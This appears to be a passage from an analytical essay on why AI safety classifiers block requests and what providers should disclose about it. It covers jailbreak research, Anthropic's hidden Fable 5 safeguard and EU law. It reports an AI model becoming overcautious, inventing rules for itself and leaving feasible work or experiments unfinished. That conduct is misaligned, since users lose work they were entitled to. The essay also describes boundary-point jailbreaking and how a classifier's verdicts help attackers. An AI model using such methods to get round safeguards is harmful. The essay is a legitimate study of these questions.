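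| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

Even if the first two systems had been equally hard to break, a drop at least as large as the one from 0.01871 to 0.00885 would occur about a quarter of the time. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce an improvement that large over the oldest system only about 4% of the time.

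Differences between the tests, as well as chance, could explain the results. The first two systems protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers expect this to have had little effect. Before testing the cascade, they also changed the questions and the way they paid testers. A system with a low rate can still be insecure. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

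Even with these doubts, the record suggests that the classifiers improved while remaining opaque. The researchers learned why earlier versions failed from the attacks and the system's design. An output classifier that never receives the question cannot decode an answer that makes sense only alongside it, and anyone who knows the classifier's inputs can work that out. The final system uses the guarded model's internal activations to detect attacks, not to explain why earlier ones succeeded.

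These cases make it hard to argue that other ways of finding the cause always fail. Those methods worked when the fault lay in the policy, in the information the classifier received, or in training data that someone thought to check. The argument could still be true of faults that leave no trace in any of these places.

### Tuning the settings automatically

A developer can also try to improve a defence without looking for causes at all, by testing many settings and keeping the best. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, did this in a small student project on an open model, Mistral-7B. There were four optional safety instructions and three settings for a classifier that filtered the answers, which makes 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations. A search program looked for the one with the lowest score:

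score = 0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmless prompts flagged + 0.1 × delay

The program ran 24 trials on ten prompts of each kind, then tested the best five more fully. It found settings about as good as those from testing all 48, in roughly an eighth of the time.

The search made tuning more efficient, but filtering lowered the success rate of jailbreaks only from 98% to about 90%. A search of this kind can find the best settings for a faulty classifier, but it cannot correct the fault, because no combination of settings can add a distinction that the classifier has not learned.

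It can also optimise a faulty measurement. Abdulkadir used one classifier both to filter answers and to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and acknowledges that the filter and the results would share its blind spots. In one setting, the system replaced every answer the classifier scored at 0.5 or more with a refusal, yet 90% of the jailbreaks still counted as successful. Unless the final count used a lower threshold, the classifier must have scored the refusals as harmful, perhaps because of the accompanying prompts. A developer who looked only at the rates would not know whether the guarded model, the filter or the measurement was at fault.

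The differences between settings were also small. The mode called "strict" blocked answers only above 0.8, so it should have stopped fewer attacks than the "mild" mode, which blocked them from 0.5. Without any safety instructions, malware requests succeeded 38% of the time in strict mode and 44% in mild mode. This difference of three prompts in 50 is the reverse of what the thresholds should produce and is probably noise.

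### Faults that nobody suspects

Explanations would be most valuable if they alerted developers to faults they had not thought to look for. They did this in the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, because the online workers could see that words from message headers had nothing to do with religion.

Later evidence was less encouraging. In 2022, Adebayo and co-authors trained image classifiers to rely on artefacts planted in the data, then tested whether several kinds of explanation would reveal this to someone who did not know what the artefact was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested that a classifier relied on an artefact when it did not. Text has similar features, such as an informal tone, which runs through a whole prompt, so highlighting the words that carry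 it might mean highlighting nearly all of them.

The refusal shortcut would be hard to notice for a different reason. If a guard model passes a harmful response and an explanation highlights the refusal phrase in it, a hurried reviewer might well accept the decision, because a refusal seems a good reason to call a response harmless. A stray header word, by comparison, looks wrong at once.

A developer who examines explanations only for blocked items will miss a shortcut that makes harmful responses look safe, because the classifier doesn't flag those responses. To find the shortcut, the developer would have to examine explanations for a sample of the items that passed, few of which would be harmful. Red-teaming and deliberate edits, such as those of Feng and colleagues, find this kind of error more directly because the tester already knows that the response is harmful.

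Newer methods rely less on a person noticing something odd. Ravuru and Srivastava compared one of them, UNMASK, on CivilComments with a search for the individual words most closely associated with each label. The top ten words were all insults and covered none of the eight groups, whereas UNMASK covered six. The result is encouraging for finding unsuspected faults, but UNMASK searches the training data and then tests the classifier, so the result does not show that a person given explanations of single verdicts would have found the same faults.

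Anthropic has begun to collect reasons for flagging conversations on a large scale. Since June 2026, Claude has assessed each conversation immediately after answering, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The assessment can record why the conversation seems harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgent it is. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything. On Fable 5, it identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

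Such records could help a developer find missed attacks. If Claude marked forty conversations as harmful for the same reason and the blocking classifier had passed them all, the developer would have a group of likely errors to study. But Claude's reason would only explain what was harmful about the conversations, so the developer would still have to work out why the classifier had passed them.

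## What to disclose, and to whom

A developer who has worked out that "venom" raised the score on the pharmacy student's question must still decide whether to tell her. Any reason the service gives her is also available to an attacker, who could use it to remove the word that revealed a request for the toxin.

### What attackers learn from a verdict

Attackers can make progress without being told why a prompt was flagged. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on one of Anthropic's policies, describes boundary-point jailbreaking, a method that the UK AI Security Institute published. A program rewrites a prompt repeatedly, using only whether the classifier flagged each version as feedback. According to the essay, the method can discover universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

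A notice that cited the words behind a block would save an attacker queries. Suppose a classifier blocks a 20-word prompt and deleting one particular word would unblock it. An attacker who sees only verdicts can find that word in at most 20 queries, by deleting each word in turn. If two words must both be deleted, there are 190 pairs to try.

Needing fewer attempts matters little to an attacker with a script and a supply of accounts, but a lot to one who would lose an account after a dozen flags. The security objection to disclosure is therefore stronger where a provider watches for repeated attempts. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

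Wang and colleagues also warn that more interpretable defences might open new routes of attack. They give this warning as part of their classification of defences and do not present it as a measured result.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual reply to this objection comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Its security should depend only on a key, a short secret that its users can easily change. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so its designers can publish everything else. Publication also lets outside experts look for flaws.

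For classifiers, the principle suggests that a defence is weak if it works only while attackers don't understand it. Determined attackers will learn how it behaves anyway, and secrecy then mostly hurts honest users.

But a classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Its weights can be secret, but an attacker doesn't need them. One harmful prompt that the classifier scores too low is enough, and every practical classifier misses some. Understanding how the classifier works makes such prompts easier to find, as it did for the attackers in the MTK tests, whereas knowing the design of a good cipher gives an attacker no comparable advantage.

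A published jailbreak can also be harder to recover from than a stolen key. Users can replace a stolen key, and the old one won't open any later message. After a jailbreak is published, the developer has to retrain the classifier, and the new version may make many of the same mistakes because it learns from the same rules and similar examples. Switching between several classifiers would help only if they failed on different prompts, and similar classifiers may not.

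Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what a designer should assume, and does not oblige anyone to publish. A developer can keep a classifier's weights private and still test it against attackers who have them. The principle is therefore a good argument for demanding such tests, but a limited one for telling every blocked user why they were blocked. Secrecy can still give a developer time to fix a flaw, as long as the developer doesn't rely on it lasting.

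### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic went further than withholding reasons and hid the fact that a safeguard had acted. It released Fable 5 on 9 June. The launch announcement listed three areas that its classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Requests flagged in these areas went to a weaker model, at that time Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised in the announcement to tell users whenever this happened.

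A fourth area appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety. It covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. For these requests, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would receive no notice. The system card named three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before it reached the model
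- adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's activations and so its behaviour
- fine-tuning a small part of the model

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Out of 1,000,000 exchanges, that would be about 300 degraded answers.

The company gave two reasons for restricting this work. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it also wanted to enforce that ban against those most willing to break it. Neither reason explains why the restriction had to be secret.

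Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported objections from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while restricting others. Much of this criticism concerned the restriction itself and would also have applied to a visible restriction.

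*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users cannot report false positives if they do not know the classifier fired. Such complaints had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers, so secrecy would deprive the company of information and much of the pressure to improve. Anthropic could also widen the safeguard's scope unnoticed, because users could not tell a broader restriction from a general decline in the model. Language model safety researchers could not tell whether the safeguard covered their own work, and some hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

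The essay also gives the best argument for the hidden design. A program that searches for jailbreaks must detect whether each attempt has succeeded. A refusal is an immediate sign of failure, whereas a slightly worse answer is hard to recognise. Readers of the essay disagreed about how long this would keep working. One expected a state-backed developer to learn the pattern within hours, while another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model at full strength could do so easily.

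Anthropic reversed the policy on Wednesday 10 June, a day after the launch. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did in cybersecurity and biology, and would tell developers using the API why a request was refused.

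According to the rest of the statement, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, visible safeguards would be "easier to work around", so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

### Whether the trade-off was real

Anthropic's claim is plausible. If attackers can test a classifier's boundary, the developer has a reason to make the classifier catch more prompts, so that any that just slip through are still fairly harmless. The safety margin on Fable 5's other classifiers works this way. Those classifiers gave visible notices, and Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Visible safeguards can therefore resist a good deal of probing, but these were also very broad.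 Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

That example also shows the value of a notice. The journalist could see the mistake and publish it, and a day or so later the same question got a normal answer. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim that the hidden safeguard produced very few false positives, because the people affected couldn't tell that they were.

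The number of false positives also doesn't fully measure the harm. A researcher who sees a notice loses some time or gets an answer from a weaker model. Without a notice, the researcher may believe a deliberately weakened answer and build an experiment on it. One reader of the essay was later visibly downgraded while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and the answer was good enough that the reader would have missed the switch without the notice. A few hidden false positives could do more damage than a larger number of visible ones, particularly in research, where a weak result can look like a failed idea.

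The essay also asks why Anthropic kept its cybersecurity safeguards visible. If hiding a safeguard made it more robust, Anthropic had more reason to hide these, because successful attacks could be more dangerous. Keeping them visible suggests that Anthropic did not consider secrecy essential even against well-motivated attackers.

### The accusations of November 2026

The policy lasted about two days, but users remained suspicious long afterwards. In late November, some accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine learning projects. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that one user compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini had trained for 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported active choices to slow down his tools. This is weak evidence because the comparison was uncontrolled and covered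 only one project, and the auditor was a competing model.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied on 28 November that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the alarm to screenshots of the outdated system card. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that he again called the failure to tell users about the June restrictions a mistake. He explained the complaints mainly as "overcaution", meaning that on long tasks Claude makes up rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful. He advised users to ask Claude to list those rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

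Anthropic's own tests suggest that users had seen a real problem, whatever its cause. The Russian-language report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying design as Fable 5.2. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

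Anthropic had also announced a new restriction. It trained Fable 5.2 to stay at about the level of Opus 5.5 in some kinds of language model research. Because this limit is part of the model, no classifier fires and there is no individual verdict to disclose. The company can publish the policy but can't notify a user each time the limit affects an answer. KIberblick adds that the exact boundary remains unclear and that no independent investigation has tested the accusations.

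A user who got a bad result in November could therefore suspect the trained limit, overcaution, an ordinary mistake or another hidden safeguard. Arbus asked for session identifiers so that Anthropic could investigate, but that process leaves users dependent on the company whose conduct they question. An outside auditor with access to the logs could settle these disputes more convincingly.

### Five levels of disclosure

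The June policy withheld even a notice, but a provider that gives notice still has to decide how much more to reveal. Here the developer is the company that runs the classifier, and each row lists what the information adds:

| What the service discloses | User | Developer | Auditor | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of each block | Knows to appeal or look elsewhere | Receives reports of false positives | Can count blocks on test prompts | Learns whether each attempt worked |
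| Policy | Can argue that a block broke the rules | Receives criticism of the rules themselves | Can judge which blocks are errors | Learns which uses the classifier targets |
| Category | Knows which part of the policy to read | Can sort complaints by subject | Can compare error rates by subject | Learns which classifier to work around |
| Cited words | Can reword or contest the reading | Gets a lead on possible shortcuts | Can delete the words and test the reason | Learns what to change first |
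| Mechanism | Gains almost nothing | Receives outside research on faults | Can examine claims that no set of test prompts could settle | Can search for jailbreaks unobserved |

Notice is the level of disclosure with the strongest case for going to everyone. Without it, the other levels are of little use to the student, because she doesn't know there is a decision to contest. Notice does give attackers the signal that boundary-point jailbreaking relies on, but a provider can limit that help by restricting repeated attempts instead of deceiving all of its users.

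The policy is also fairly safe to publish. Attackers can learn from it what the developer intended to block, but a jailbreak depends on where the classifier departs from that intention. Telling users which category their blocked request fell under adds little if they have read the policy, unless the policy covers many subjects and the request's wording fits several of them.

Whether the notice should cite words from the question is harder to decide. Of these disclosures, cited words are the least detailed that would tell the student what in her question mattered, but they are also the most direct help to an attacker with few attempts. They must also reflect what the classifier reacted to. If it had reacted to her informal tone and the notice cited "venom", the notice would mislead the attacker, but it would also lead the student and the developer to try to fix the wrong problem.

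A provider could give different people different amounts of detail. It could show cited words to its own reviewers, to auditors under a duty of confidentiality and to users whose identity and work it has checked, while the public gets a notice and a category. Anthropic already varies access in a similar way. At Fable 5's launch, it planned to let selected biology researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards. People trusted with that access could presumably also be told why a request was blocked. The drawback is that students without institutional backing would probably be the last to qualify.

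Publishing the mechanism poses the largest security risk. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can test millions of prompts on a private computer, where the provider can't see the attempts or suspend an account. An auditor can inspect the same weights under supervision, so auditing doesn't require publication.

### A published policy, an appeal and a customer's own records

Anthropic's list of cybersecurity uses shows how a detailed policy can help users. Anthropic classes debugging, log analysis and the reverse engineering of malware as benign, and states that any blocks on benign uses are likely to be false positives. A programmer whose debugging request is blocked can cite that statement in an appeal. Anthropic also lists some activities that these classifiers don't cover, including cheating in games and solving captchas.

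For other work, the list is less helpful. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks "a large fraction" of them, so the company may intend a block even when it doesn't consider the activity very concerning. The rule on finding software vulnerabilities depends on whether other widely available models could find the same ones. A user can hardly know that beforehand, and the answer will change as those models improve.

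The list gives attackers some guidance. Someone who wants to improve malware, which is prohibited, could present the work as reverse engineering, which is allowed. But the two are known to be similar, so an attacker could guess this disguise without the list. The list seems to help honest users more than it helps attackers, although nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

In its June statement, Anthropic directed users who want to challenge a block to a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button on the fallback message in its apps, and an appeal form for the programming interface. Anthropic said these reports help tune the classifiers. Tuning may spare later users the same mistake, but it is not a decision on the blocked request. An appeal in the fuller sense that Lipton describes would need someone who could reverse the block and tell the user the result.

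Anthropic also wants outsiders to report successful attacks privately through HackerOne, a bug-reporting service. Its draft severity scale rewards confidentiality by giving the highest discoverability score to a jailbreak that is already public, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Secrecy is reasonable here because it gives the developer time to fix a known fault and doesn't hide a decision from the person it affects.

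Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends information to another recipient, the company that pays for Claude. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta on 24 November. It helps customers whose data Anthropic does not retain to spot misuse spread over many requests, and the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

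A business customer may be able to judge a flag better than Anthropic can. For example, if an employee's requests look like an attack, the employer can check whether it hired that person to test its systems. But if Anthropic tells only the employer, the employee might face questions about a pattern of requests without seeing what the system flagged. The employer would therefore need its own rules for notifying employees and letting them appeal.

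### What European law requires

Three European Union laws give people a right to reasons for certain decisions, but none clearly entitles the student to be told why one question was blocked.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, comes closest in content. It applies when a hosting service restricts material that a user provided because the material is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The restrictions include removing or demoting the material and suspending the service or the account. The service must then give "a clear and specific statement of reasons". For a breach of its terms, this has to include:

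- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means
- the term that the user broke, and why the material breaks it
- the ways in which the user can seek redress

The code "bio" would probably not satisfy these requirements, but they don't require the provider to disclose how the classifier works. The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, and a provider could argue that security limits how precise it can be.

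It is unsettled whether Article 17 applies to chatbots at all. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot stores conversations, but when a classifier blocks the captopril question, it prevents a new answer and leaves the student's text in place. The argument for applying Article 17 is stronger if a service removes a conversation she shared through a public link, or suspends her account. Article 17 lists demotion partly because lawmakers were concerned about "shadow banning", in which a platform restricts users without their knowledge. The hidden safeguard on Fable 5 raised a similar concern, but it weakened the model's answers and didn't demote anything a user had posted.

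The General Data Protection Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, applies to the processing of personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

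The Court of Justice explained that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

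That suggestion resembles the deletion test for explanations. Telling the student that her question would have passed without "venom" might meet the standard, while giving her the classifier's weights would not. The Court also ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A provider worried about jailbreaks could ask for the same treatment, although the ruling concerned trade secrets and other people's data and did not consider attackers.

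These rights depend on whether the block affects the person significantly enough. A classifier's verdict is normally fully automated, and a question linked to an account is probably personal data. But losing one answer about captopril, or getting it from a weaker model, is far less serious than being refused credit. A security professional who loses a tool needed for work, or a user whose account is suspended, would have a better claim. A series of small blocks is harder to classify. Even without a significant effect, Article 15 lets the student request a copy of her personal data, which might include a stored flag but would not include the reason for it.

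Article 86 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the narrowest reach. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one used for recruitment or credit scoring, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A classifier that blocks jailbreaks in a general chatbot is not on that list. If a university used a similar classifier to detect cheating in an exam, the system could fall under the entry for monitoring students during tests. If it did, a student who failed the exam because of a flag would have a much stronger right to an explanation than a chatbot user whose question about captopril went unanswered.
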